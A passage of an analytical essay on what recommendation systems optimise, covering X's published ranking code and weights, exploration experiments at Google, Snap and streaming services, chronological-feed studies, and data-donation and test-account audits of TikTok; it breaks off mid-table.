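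Someone who held these logs could infer what political content a user sees and perhaps which politics they favour. X might equally want the counts to check its feed for political bias. The code doesn't show whether X has turned the logging on, or whether the data reaches advertising, user profiles or the training of other models. Even if X does all of this, it would be recording what people see, which is no reason to think it chooses posts to find out their politics.

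### What the 2026 repository adds

Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the second repository. Their work began before it became public, and X's help pages still referred to the first one.

Musk promised on 10 January 2026 to publish the new code within a week and again every four weeks, PPC Land reported. The code appeared on 20 January, and a major update followed in May. The new ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, adapted from xAI's Grok-1. It uses a user's past reactions to predict how likely they are to like, reply to or repost each candidate post, or to block its author, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). A weighted sum of these predictions gives each post its score. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found 22 weighted actions in the May code, so people at the company were still deciding how much each action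 counted, even though xAI had announced that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature".

The values of these weights were missing at first; X withheld them for "security reasons", according to Dataconomy. Roberg, in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the May code referred to a missing module that held the weights. The May update included a small two-layer sample version of Phoenix that anyone can run. It demonstrates the mechanism, but its predictions need not match the full model's, and without the weights nobody could turn its predictions into X's ranking. xAI's description of the scoring stage included no term for exploration.

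That changed on 13 August 2026, when X added a configuration file with working weights, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). Copying a link has a weight of 20, and a like has a weight of 0.5. The next table applies some of the August weights, as given in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, to invented predictions for one post.

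| Reaction | Weight | Prediction | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.05% | 0.010 |
| Dwell time | 0.004 per second | 6 seconds | 0.024 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.005 |

Likes contribute twice as much to this post's score as copied links, because likes are far more common. The headline is still right about the exchange rate, since one more expected copy of the link raises the score as much as 40 more expected likes. But X's managers may not value a copied link that highly. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that, according to the code, the weights also compensate for how rare an action is, so part of the factor of 40 may be a technical adjustment.

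Dwell time, which Narayanan was glad not to find in 2023, now adds the most points in this example. This assumes the model outputs plain seconds, which it may not.

X's weights keep changing. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight of "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, when a like was weighted at 0.708. The penalty grew from the equivalent of 2.2 copied links to 2.8, but if a like was weighted at 0.5 in August, it shrank from about 86 likes to 79. An auditor who tracked only the "not interested" weight would have concluded that the penalty had grown relative to every other action.

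Both of these detailed readings come from individuals who used AI to go through the code, and they disagree on basic facts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions, while Mick counts 31. Their details are less reliable than those of Bekavac and Mayer, who checked every claim against one specific version of the code.

### Exploration in X's code

The August code contains an explicit exploration step. It can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. An optional mode, off by default, chooses the post by Thompson sampling of the candidates' like rates. By December, according to Mick, X had extended exploration to authors with up to 50,000 followers but limited it to a post's first two hours or 200 views.

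These trials collect information about new posts for the benefit of later viewers, so X has good reason to run them for engagement. X may also want to keep small creators from leaving. Neither reason requires X to value information about the viewer, and the published descriptions of the step mention no reward for it. The optional mode looks for posts with high like rates, so it also gathers information for the sake of engagement.

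Another optional setting, also off by default, multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.00001 for people who have just joined, leaving them with little besides posts from accounts they follow. This suggests the setting is not meant for learning about new users, since a platform trying to learn their tastes would more likely raise those scores.

The August code is the best public evidence so far about whether a large platform gives separate weight to learning about a viewer, and it counts somewhat against X's scoring formula doing so. The evidence has two large gaps. X could run code that differs from what it publishes. A bonus for information could also be in Phoenix's training target, where Google's researchers put their bonus for discovery, and the published weights would look the same.

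Advertising also affects the order of posts. After ranking, the system can move ordinary posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable ones, which someone reading only the weights would miss.

### When a language model makes the judgement

Language models make this kind of code harder to inspect, though some parts more than others. John Thickstun, quoted in Dataconomy, says decisions are moving into neural networks that even the company's engineers can't understand. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* calls the publication of X's code not very meaningful, because AI fills most of the feed and the data behind it is unclear.

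That objection is strong when explaining why someone saw a particular post, but weaker when identifying what the system rewards. Twitter's ranking model was already a learned model that outsiders couldn't run, and a published set of weights defines the reward whether the predictions come from a transformer or something simpler.

The larger loss is of information about how posts are labelled. In 2023, Twitter published the training code and the eight categories for its abuse classifier, so a researcher with further access could have examined how the model classified posts. By 2025, Grok was supplying labels such as "spam", "low quality" and "slop", and the release included their names but no definitions. Publishing Grok's prompts and weights would help, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that a language model may label the same post differently on a second run. X stores the first label and uses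 it from then on, so an auditor would need the stored labels too.

Such labels may also be starting to change the reward itself. On 19 November 2026 X added new ones, still switched off, for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to Mick, a December release made the system check these labels when building a feed. X says the reply label means that predicted replies "are not counted when ranking this post". If the rule is active, we can no longer infer what a reply is worth from its published weight of 5, because Grok first determines whether it counts. Mick believes the rule is active but couldn't confirm it, because the final switch isn't in the public code.

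### Artefacts that would settle more

Bekavac and Mayer ask for production settings, documentation of the language model's labels, a list of the code that the live feed uses, and releases that keep pace with the running system. They make the last request because the first repository has had only two substantive updates since it opened, although Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours.

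| Artefact | What an auditor could find out |
|---|---|
| Dated weights for every experiment group | Which reactions X rewards, and when that changed |
| Scores for the same posts with and without the checkmark | Whether paying raises a post's score |
| Prompts, definitions and a sample of stored labels | What Grok treats as spam or as fishing for replies |
| Phoenix's training code and reward | Whether the model earns anything for information about users |
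| Destinations of the political logs | Whether other parts of the company use them |
| Independent checks of the live system | Whether X runs the code it publishes |

Musk promised the last of these in July 2026. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), once X has finished a security review and open-sourced everything, it will invite third parties to verify that the running system matches the public code.

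To find out whether the benefits of X's trials of new posts outweigh the drawbacks, an auditor would also need logs of who saw the posts and what they did afterwards. Authors just below the published follower limit are eligible for trials and otherwise much like those just above it, so comparing the two groups would give a fair estimate of how a trial affects a post. The comparison wouldn't show whether trials make viewers come back more often, because the same person sees posts from both groups. To measure that, X would have to switch the trials off for a random group of users.

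## Experiments on real users

Source code can show that a platform explores, but measuring how the exploration affects users requires experiments on real users. A platform with over 10 million monthly users typically runs 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with staff from 15 platforms. Companies publish few of these experiments, and they have more reason to publish the ones that went well. Outside researchers have run a handful of their own, several on Twitter or X.

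### Why ordinary tests undervalue exploration

Exploration often looks useless or slightly harmful in an ordinary A/B test, partly because both groups of users draw on the same stock of videos. Suppose a platform shows unproven videos to 1% of its users, which lowers their engagement by 0.5%. If all users took part, the good videos discovered would raise everyone's engagement by 2%. With only 1% taking part, the platform discovers far fewer, say enough to raise engagement by 0.02%, and the comparison group sees those videos too. The test therefore shows a loss of 0.5%, although a full launch would bring a net gain of 1.5%.

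Google researchers tackled this problem on one of the largest short-video platforms, in work that appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in final form in 2024. They gave each arm of the experiment a share of the users and a matching share of the videos, and users saw only the videos in their own arm. A video that became popular through exploration could then benefit only the arm that had explored. The researchers counted a video as successful if it later passed a set number of positive reactions. Exploration raised the number of successful videos by 119.4% under one threshold and 58.5% under another, both applied over seven days. Over three months, the gain was about 50%.

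These figures measure the number of successful videos, not engagement. To connect the two, the researchers withheld part of the stock of videos from some users for four weeks, and those users had a worse experience by the platform's own measures. The case for exploration is therefore reasonable but indirect. Exploration adds to the stock of proven videos, and a smaller stock is worse for users, but the videos withheld in a test may not resemble the ones that exploration discovers.

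Dividing creators between test groups also reduces the time viewers spend on the feed. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect at Snap by comparing groups that had the same ranking but could see different shares of the creators. With 10% of viewers in each group, those who could see 10% of creators spent 12.3% less time on exploration content than those who could see 70%. In a smaller arm, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, the reduction was 29.8%. Across the whole feed, the reductions were about a tenth as large.

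Their explanation is that a viewer gets the best match among the available candidates, and the best of a few is usually worse than the best of many. If match quality follows an exponential distribution, keeping a fraction p of n candidates lowers the expected quality of the best match by about

ln(1/p) / (ln n + 0.577).

Keeping a tenth of the candidates then means a loss of 31% if there were originally 1,000 and 16% if there were a million. If a few matches are vastly better than the rest, the loss doesn't shrink as the platform grows. In Google's design, the exploring arm and its comparison arm both had a reduced stock, so the loss doesn't obviously favour either. But the gains were measured with a smaller stock than a full launch would have, and might be different in a full launch.

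The Google experiment is mainly about exploring items. The system used viewers' reactions to identify which new videos deserved a wider audience, much as Waze uses data from the drivers it sends down a road to assess that road. A platform would have the same reason to do this even if it had no interest in any individual viewer's tastes.

### Exploring a person's tastes

What a system learns about a person's tastes mostly improves that person's own recommendations, and each person stays in one arm of an A/B test throughout. An ordinary A/B test can therefore capture much of the benefit if it runs long enough. Chen and colleagues tested a discovery bonus at Google for six weeks. The treatment group engaged with more topics than the comparison group every week, and the gap widened over time. In a further test, the researchers also marked for the model which items in a user's history had been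 surprising successes. Significantly more casual users (those active on one to four days in a fortnight) became core users than with the bonus alone.

They also tested a cruder form of exploration that made the model's choices more random. At its stronger setting, recommendations were about as diverse in topic as with the discovery bonus, but live results were slightly worse than without the added randomness. In offline tests, 4.4% of recommendations with the bonus were both new to the user and enjoyed, compared with 3.3% with the added randomness and 3.7% with neither.

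By Chen and colleagues' standard of enjoyment and return visits, only the bonus was worth having, though a platform that valued information for its own sake might still have some use for the random version. The definition of novelty also mattered, because overall enjoyment didn't change when the researchers rewarded new creators instead of new topics.

More recent systems use language models to predict what else a person might like. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one on a short-video platform with billions of users. The model takes two of a user's interests and proposes a topic the user has never engaged with. The first version was already in production, but some of its proposals had no logical connection to the user's interests.

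The engineers first tried to retrain the model with a reward for pleasing users. It began to propose "cat", "BTS" and "toys" over and over, and soon stopped producing answers in the required format. They then went back to the model without this retraining, generated five times as many proposals, and used a second model, trained on users' past reactions, to pick the most promising. In live tests, people responded better to the videos and engaged with more topics, though the share of unfamiliar topics fell slightly. The new version went into production. It discards proposals that users will probably dislike, even though some of them might have revealed just as much about those users, which would be odd if the main aim were to collect information.

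A related Google system writes short descriptions of a person's existing interests and suggests new ones. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the system on a video platform for over 30 days. Watch time rose by 0.04%, the number of active users by 0.03% and the number of topics people engaged with by 0.04%. Such small differences are detectable only because the platform has billions of users.

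Within the treatment group, videos that the system found through the suggested new interests got 40.91% fewer showings than videos it found through existing interests, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when shown. This suggests that the ranking stage set a higher bar for unfamiliar videos, perhaps because it underestimates videos it has little data on. If it instead gave them a bonus for the data gained by showing them, it would let in weaker ones, and people would probably watch those less. This evidence is weaker than a proper outcome test because it compares averages rather than the last videos admitted from each group.

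Other companies report similar gains. *ConAlign* (2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that recovers user interests suppressed by biased training. It raised daily users by 0.069% (95% confidence interval 0.01% to 0.13%), and short-term engagement was steady or higher. On a short-video app with about 100 million users, *NEXT* (2026) added a source of videos that a model picked by reasoning about what might follow from the last video. Watch time rose by 0.53% and the number of different videos shown by 0.51%.

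The Chinese shopping app Dewu tested an extra retrieval channel for interests that a model inferred from each user's searches over the past 30 days. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that two measures of novelty rose by 4.62% and 4.85%, and a measure of click-through by 0.07%. Once people clicked on the new items, the app's other channels quickly began recommending more items that matched those interests, as instrumental learning predicts.

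In these tests, exploration gained at least as much engagement as it lost, so they can't show how much engagement a company would give up for information. *Where to Explore* (Chen and Hegde, 2025) comes closer to showing this. To collect data that the system's earlier choices hadn't skewed, Chen and Hegde added a row of randomly chosen titles, called "Something Completely Different", to the home page of a streaming service with over 100 million monthly users. They limited the loss of engagement by placing the row at a depth that about 10% of sessions reach and that contributes about 1% of the home page's engagement.

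Engagement was 0.28% higher with this row than without any random titles, and 0.13% lower with random titles scattered through the main recommendation row instead. Neither difference is statistically significant. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.01% to +0.57% for the separate row and −0.45% to +0.19% for the scattered titles, so a modest loss from scattering is quite possible.

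This company clearly wanted the data, since it gave up space on its home page to get them. But it would move or remove the random titles if engagement fell significantly. It also used the data to choose candidates elsewhere on the service, which raised engagement significantly. The company seems to have run the row much more to increase later engagement than out of a separate interest in viewers.

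### What a sacrifice of engagement shows

Suppose a leaked launch review showed that a platform had kept a form of exploration even though it reduced watch time by 0.3% in a two-week test. The platform may have expected exploration to increase engagement later by more than it lost during the test, so the review alone wouldn't show that it values data more than engagement.

The participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop all agreed that platforms care most about long-term business results, usually over a quarter or a year, and that ordinary tests are too short to measure them. Tests typically last between three days and three months. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) similarly says that company leaders would generally give up a lot of engagement to get more daily users, and would give up daily users now if they were confident of having more later.

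Effects on return visits can also be slow to appear. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the remaining gap shrinks by a constant percentage each day, a one-week test measures about 15% of the eventual effect and a two-week test about 28%. YouTube tested more varied home-page recommendations for over four months. The number of people who watched at least one video a day went up, and the effect was still growing.

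Less often, an early loss turns into a later gain. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. The workshop participants thought published work exaggerates reversals because they make better stories. They expected reversals mainly with changes to content quality or relevance, aggressive monetisation in games, and some pricing tests. For example, when Facebook cut its notifications down to the relevant ones, people spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they spent more time there than the comparison group.

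Exploration isn't on that list, so a platform shouldn't assume that every loss will pay off later. It needs a specific reason to expect the payoff. For new videos, Google's experiment with the divided stock provides one, because part of the benefit goes to users outside the test group. For individual tastes, the system can use what it learns about a person for months afterwards, and the widening gap in Chen and colleagues' test gives some support for expecting a payoff there.

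An experiment could show that long-term engagement doesn't fully explain exploration only if it ran long enough for the benefits to arrive, counted the benefits to other users, and still found a loss in engagement. The company would also have to keep exploring despite that result, with no other good reason such as keeping new creators on the platform. No experiment described here comes near meeting these conditions.

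Few companies could easily run a long test of a learning system. Sigerson and colleagues know of at least seven platforms that have tested a single feature for three months or more. The groups in a long test of a learning system are also hard to keep apart. If one model trains on data from both groups, what it learns from the exploring group improves recommendations for the other. Keeping the data separate avoids this, but the system tested may then behave differently from the one that launches.

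The same timing problem makes advertising look better than it is. When the music service Pandora varied the number of advertisements in a 21-month experiment, the effects after one year could be more than double those after two months. A company that relied on short tests would see most of the extra revenue but only part of the damage. It could unintentionally end up with more advertisements and less exploration than is in its long-term interest.

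### Comparing engagement ranking with other rankings

Another kind of experiment replaces the ranking, usually with chronological order. Twitter has kept one group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 analysis found that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In 2018 Facebook tried a partly chronological feed. Time spent had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

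People with chronological feeds also saw a larger share of low-quality posts. In Twitter's chronological group, the share of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher. In the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, whose interpretation researchers still dispute, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The quality terms in the platforms' normal rankings probably explain much of the difference. If so, it is evidence that the scoring formulas had a second objective, besides engagement, with some effect on what people saw.

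A chronological feed can also serve as a baseline for outside researchers. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* compared the two Twitter feeds of the same people at the same time. According to a reanalysis of the data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025), the study had 806 participants living in the United States and ran from 11 to 27 February 2023. Because each participant served as their own comparison, differences between people can't explain differences between the feeds.

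Of the political tweets in the engagement-based feed, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side. In the chronological feed, the figures were 52% and 38%. Participants also rated whether they wanted to see tweets like these, and their ratings of political tweets were 0.18 standard deviations lower for the engagement-based feed than for the chronological one. The researchers then built a third feed that ranked tweets by these stated preferences. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more material that agreed with the reader's politics.

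Twitter's ranking was therefore not good at giving people the political tweets they said they wanted. This fits the code Twitter released a month later, which weighted replies heavily. Such a weighting also promotes tweets that people reply to because they are annoyed, so this doesn't show that anyone at Twitter wanted angry users.

The reanalysis shows how an auditor could infer the wrong objective from an effect. The engagement-based feed increased the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of left-leaning ones, for both Democrats and Republicans. But the advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how agitating the accounts' posts were, whether the accounts were verified, and whether Elon Musk had replied to or retweeted them, so a ranking formula with no political term could have produced it. Musk's account reached 179 of the participants in their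 analysis through the engagement-based feed and 94 through the chronological one. His was also the account that most of them followed, so we can't tell from the data whether his prominence came from predicted engagement or from special treatment.

Researchers can also change the feed themselves. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, recruited 1,256 X users who installed a browser extension during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a language model flagged posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. Seeing less of this material made participants feel warmer towards the other party by a little over two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount.

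This is good evidence about the effects of certain posts, but almost none about X's objective. The researchers chose the new ranking, so the result would be the same whether X had been maximising replies, revenue or anything else. The method could be more useful for studying what platforms gain by learning about users. Researchers could use a similar extension to show randomly chosen people more unfamiliar topics and see whether they use the platform more in the following months. That would help estimate how much exploration adds to later engagement. The experiment would have to run for far longer than ten days, and a desktop browser extension would miss what people do on their phones.

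The largest of the independent experiments on X changed only a setting that X already offers. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, Nature, 2026) assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more. They also moved towards conservative positions on some questions, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, and became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise. Their party identification and their hostility towards the other party didn't change significantly.

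Switching the algorithmic feed off had no comparable effect. The feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after switching it off. This helps explain why experiments that only turn an algorithm off may find so little effect.

The increase in use is to be expected if X's formula rewards engagement. The political shift is harder to interpret. The algorithmic feed contained more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news media, but Efstratiou and colleagues' results from a few months earlier show how that could happen without a political objective. Random assignment establishes that the feed caused the shift, but not why X ranked posts that way, since either a deliberate preference for conservative posts or a weight on replies could have had this effect.

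### Surveys and quality ratings

Platforms have also learned a good deal about ranking from signals other than engagement. Most large platforms give substantial weight to quality scores, which are ratings of an item that don't depend on who sees it. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice", and Google employs raters to judge search results. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop used surveys about individual items, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys in recommendation "far from pervasive". Both may be right if surveys are common at the largest companies and rare elsewhere.

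A company that gives weight to quality may still be pursuing engagement. Facebook's long test with fewer quality terms and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos both suggest that favouring quality can reduce activity at first and increase it later. Cunningham and colleagues list other reasons for the weight, including ethical conviction and pressure from advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press. In principle, an experiment could separate these reasons from retention by finding the weight on quality that keeps the most users. If the company's actual weight were higher, something else would have to explain the excess.

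Platforms have trouble finding the weights that retain the most users. Estimating these weights from experiments would require many large, long tests. Estimates from ordinary logs are more precise but biased, since people who comment a lot differ from other users. Workshop participants agreed on the rough pattern that actions that take effort or show clear intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tend to matter more for retention than a quick like. A platform may therefore give such an action a large weight because it guesses that the action predicts retention, rather than because it wants the action itself.

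Sometimes a company changes the weights for one subject only. In 2021 Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares when it ranked political posts, but kept counting them for other posts. Two other platforms at the workshop also had special rankings for political and health content. With a change like Facebook's, a company gives up engagement that it seeks on other subjects. The reason could still be retention, if political quarrels drive people away, but it could also be fear of another scandal.

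Outsiders who study only the posts in people's feeds can misjudge how quality and engagement are related, because the ranking itself can create a correlation between them. Take 400 posts, and suppose that quality has nothing to do with engagement: 100 are good and engaging, 100 good but dull, 100 bad but engaging, and 100 bad and dull. A feed that rewards both quality and engagement drops the bad, dull posts. Half of the 200 remaining engaging posts are good, but all 100 remaining dull posts are. Someone who sees only the feed would conclude that engaging posts tend to be worse.

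Cunningham and colleagues' participants thought the conflict is real and often large, but they based this partly on internal data. The cleanest evidence comes from items that a system shows regardless of their score, such as the streaming service's random row. An auditor who wants to know what a ranking gives up for quality would do well to ask for the records of these items first.

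## Donated viewing histories and test accounts

Platforms rarely share records of their own experiments, but outsiders can study a feed without the platform's help. Users can give researchers copies of their viewing histories (data donation), which show what real people see. Researchers can also run automated test accounts, changing one thing at a time and recording what each account receives. Much of the recent work concerns TikTok, which starts personalising its main feed, the For You page, before a new user has followed anyone.

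### How people donate their records

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. TikTok users can request theirs in the app's settings and download it a few days later. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou et al., 2023) reports that the file records which videos the person watched and when they started each one, along with their likes, searches, shares, comments, purchases and private messages. Researchers therefore have to decide which parts to remove, ideally on the donor's own device, before the donor sends them anything.

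Donated viewing histories are long. For *SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos efficiently, 100 TikTok users donated their histories for $15 each. The files covered 170 to 450 days and contained a median of 46,600 different videos. Few test accounts play more than a few thousand.

*Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) notes, however, that people who complete a donation may differ from those who don't, and that trust in the researchers makes completion more likely. In one study, TikTok users were less likely to finish donating than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. The format and completeness of the files also change over time.

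A donated history doesn't include the candidate videos the system didn't show, or the reactions it predicted. Researchers also can't rerun a donor's past with one like removed, so to test the effect of a single like they need accounts they control.

### How a test account works

Researchers start by registering an account with a new email address and an invented date of birth. For *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) then had to use each new TikTok account by hand for two to four days before it could like videos or follow people. They stopped using an account by hand when advertisements appeared, which they took as a sign that TikTok regarded the user as real.

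Auditors must also isolate the accounts from each other. If two accounts share stored browser data or an advertising identifier, the platform may connect them, and one account's behaviour could affect the other's feed. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran every account in a separate software container, used each one only once, and worked from machines physically in the country. Many researchers instead use proxy servers, which make an account appear to be somewhere else. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) found that some of its proxies were not in the country the provider had promised.

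A script then gives the account an interest, typically by searching for a topic and watching the first 25 relevant videos. It then scrolls through the feed, watches videos that match the interest and skips the rest. Older scripts recognise a topic by its hashtags, while newer ones use a language model. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared their model's judgements with the majority view of four people. The two agreed on about 94% to 96% of videos, but the model missed about a fifth of the cooking videos. Such mistakes distort the count of relevant videos. They also distort the feed itself, because the account skips videos it should have watched.

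Even recording the feed can change it. Kaplan and colleagues identified videos from the app's network traffic instead of tapping the share button, because TikTok might treat a tap as a sign of interest. Le and colleagues used the sharing function to copy every video's link. If TikTok gave copied links as much weight as X did in August 2026, this would have been a strong signal of interest.

Researchers also need a control account that runs at the same time and behaves identically except for the action under study. Two accounts that do exactly the same thing still receive different videos, so researchers have to measure this background difference too. An action has a measurable effect only if it makes the feeds differ by more than that. Mosnar and colleagues compared feeds by dividing the number of hashtags two videos share by the number of different hashtags they have between them. Two identical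 accounts had an average similarity of only 10%. In an audit published in 2022, the comparable figure was 35%.

### How much of a TikTok feed follows from past behaviour

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues used donated histories to estimate how much of the feed is exploitation. Their data came from Zannettou and colleagues, whose 347 donors had watched 4.9 million different videos a total of 9.2 million times. The files identify videos only by number, so the researchers had to look up descriptions, which were still available for 4.1 million videos. They then analysed the first thousand recommendations of the 220 donors who had at least that many.

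Their method goes through each history in order and looks for connections to what came before. A video counts as exploitation if it meets at least one of seven conditions:

- It has the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos.
- It shares a hashtag with one of those 50 that the user liked.
- It has the same creator as one that the user liked.
- It shares a hashtag with one that the user watched to the end.
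- It has the same creator as one that the user watched to the end.
- It shares a hashtag with any earlier video that the user saved as a favourite.
- It is connected to an account that the user already followed.

All other videos count as exploration. Vombatkere and colleagues first removed generic hashtags such as #fyp and grouped hashtags with similar meanings, such as #bieber and #belieber.

Some videos will meet a condition by chance, so the researchers made two comparisons. In the first, they took the videos at each position in the histories and redistributed them randomly among the donors. About 20% of the videos in these shuffled histories still counted as exploitation. In the second, five automated accounts each went through 1,000 videos on TikTok's website around the start of 2023. One skipped everything, one watched everything, and one chose between the two at random. The other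 two liked videos and followed creators at random, and one of them watched everything while the other watched half. For these five accounts, 31% of the videos counted as exploitation.

The figure for the real users was slightly over 50%. Allowing for chance matches, Vombatkere and colleagues concluded that TikTok exploited users' interests in 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos.

The lower figure, 50% minus 20%, overcorrects a little because only videos that are not exploitation can match by chance. If p is the true share of exploitation and 20% of the remaining videos match by chance, then p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.5, which gives p = 37.5%. This still assumes that the conditions catch every case of exploitation. Vombatkere and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may miss some, and that the result can be a lower bound.

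### Why the remainder is not a measure of exploration

This method labels a recommended video "exploration" if it meets none of the seven conditions. Suppose the system shows a pottery video to someone who likes baking videos because thousands of people with similar histories watched it to the end. This is exploitation, because the system is using existing viewing data to predict, with fairly high confidence, that this person will also finish the video. But the method labels it exploration because the video shares no hashtag or creator with anything in the person's history.

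The same label covers nationwide hits, videos without useful hashtags, and the "forced recommendations" that TikTok's leaked document describes as a remedy for boredom. Videos can also be mislabelled in the other direction. If TikTok tries out an unknown baker's first video on someone who likes baking, the video counts as exploitation because of the shared hashtag, although TikTok may be showing it to find out how good it is.

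Vombatkere and colleagues had no record of why TikTok chose any video. They suggest the many remaining videos could help TikTok infer people's interests, or could keep people on the app by showing them things outside their known interests. Only the first would be exploration in the sense of gathering information, and even then TikTok could be gathering it solely to increase engagement.

They also tried to check the labels with a personalisation score. For each video, they calculated the share of the 220 histories in which it would have received the same label at the same position, and subtracted that share from one. Videos labelled exploitation scored 0.83 on average and those labelled exploration 0.08. The high exploitation score does little to confirm the labels, because chance would produce a score of roughly 0.8. In the shuffled histories, a video earned the exploitation label about one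 time in five, so a video with that label would also have it in about a fifth of other people's histories by chance. The score also relies on the same seven conditions as the labels, so it can't identify the personalised videos those conditions miss.

The share of exploitation was roughly stable after the first hundred videos. If TikTok were exploring mainly to learn what new users like, we might expect the share to rise for longer. But a donated file doesn't necessarily start when the account was opened. The histories in *SILC* covered only recent activity, and if the older files did too, some donors' "first" thousand videos came from partway through their use of the account. A thousand videos is also a small fraction of the average donor's total of about 26,500.

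The study's second result, that liking and following are the main drivers of personalisation, is partly a product of its method. The quarter of users with the most exploitation had liked 14% of their videos, and 30% of their videos came from accounts they followed. The figures for the bottom quarter were 3% and 2%. But the study also uses likes and follows to decide which videos to label as exploitation. When someone likes more videos, later videos have more chances to match one of them and get the label, even if TikTok ignores the likes.

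### What changed when researchers repeated the audits

Test accounts avoid this circularity because researchers decide which of the accounts like, follow or watch. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues reran earlier TikTok audits, including parts of Vombatkere and colleagues' study. They set up 17 scenarios with paired accounts and ran each account through four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart. The replication took about nine person-months because earlier code was missing or no longer worked.

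Earlier audits had found that following other users had the strongest effect on recommendations, but Mosnar and colleagues concluded that the strongest effect now came from watching videos. This effect was small when an account watched only part of a video and much stronger when it played the video four times.

However, this conclusion depends on the measure. The researchers first looked at popularity, on the theory that a feed moves from widely watched videos to niche ones as it becomes personalised. For accounts that liked videos or followed creators at random, average play counts fell by 67% from the first 125 videos to the last 125, compared with 18% for their controls. For accounts that watched randomly chosen videos for longer, play counts fell by only 2%, compared with 38% for their controls. By this measure, liking and following made feeds more personalised than those of the controls,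 while watching for longer made them less personalised.

They then measured how often videos in two feeds shared a hashtag. By this measure, accounts that watched some videos for longer became less similar to their controls, by about 2% when those videos were chosen at random and 1% when they were chosen based on interests. Liking random videos made the feeds more alike. The finding about watching rests mainly on these small differences in hashtags.

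The result for liking looked more like learning. When some accounts liked every video that matched a list of interests, the share of matching videos in their feeds fell at first. After about 1,000 videos it rose sharply and overtook the share for accounts that showed the same interests by watching. Mosnar and colleagues interpreted this as exploration followed by exploitation, and it also fits instrumental learning.

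But TikTok may never have taken the likes into account. When the researchers requested the accounts' data under the GDPR, the viewing histories matched the scripts almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Likes and follows were also missing for genuine users who had used only TikTok's website, while those made in the phone app were included. The recommender may still have used the likes, since the files could be incomplete. If it didn't, the early "exploration" was the feed TikTok shows an account with no likes or follows, and the later rise had some other cause. The turning point also falls where an account's four planned sessions ended, so there is little evidence of how a single account's feed developed afterwards.

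### Whether TikTok's controls work

Kaplan and colleagues tested the phone app, which accounts for about two thirds of TikTok's traffic. They also found a way to give several new accounts the same viewing history as an existing one. As a check, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. They then recorded the next 200 videos in each account's feed without signalling to TikTok that anyone had watched or skipped them. The clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, and many more than accounts without a history.

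Clones avoid a problem with ordinary controls, where the accounts may have diverged before the experiment begins. The researchers first trained accounts to watch cooking, fitness or sports betting videos. Some clones then skipped these videos, while others watched them and marked them "Not Interested". After 200 videos, one account of each kind went back to watching the topic. The researchers counted a "relapse" if that account then received significantly more videos on the topic than a clone that continued to show disinterest. They ran the experiment five times per topic.

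| Topic | Share of feed without training | Share after showing interest | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
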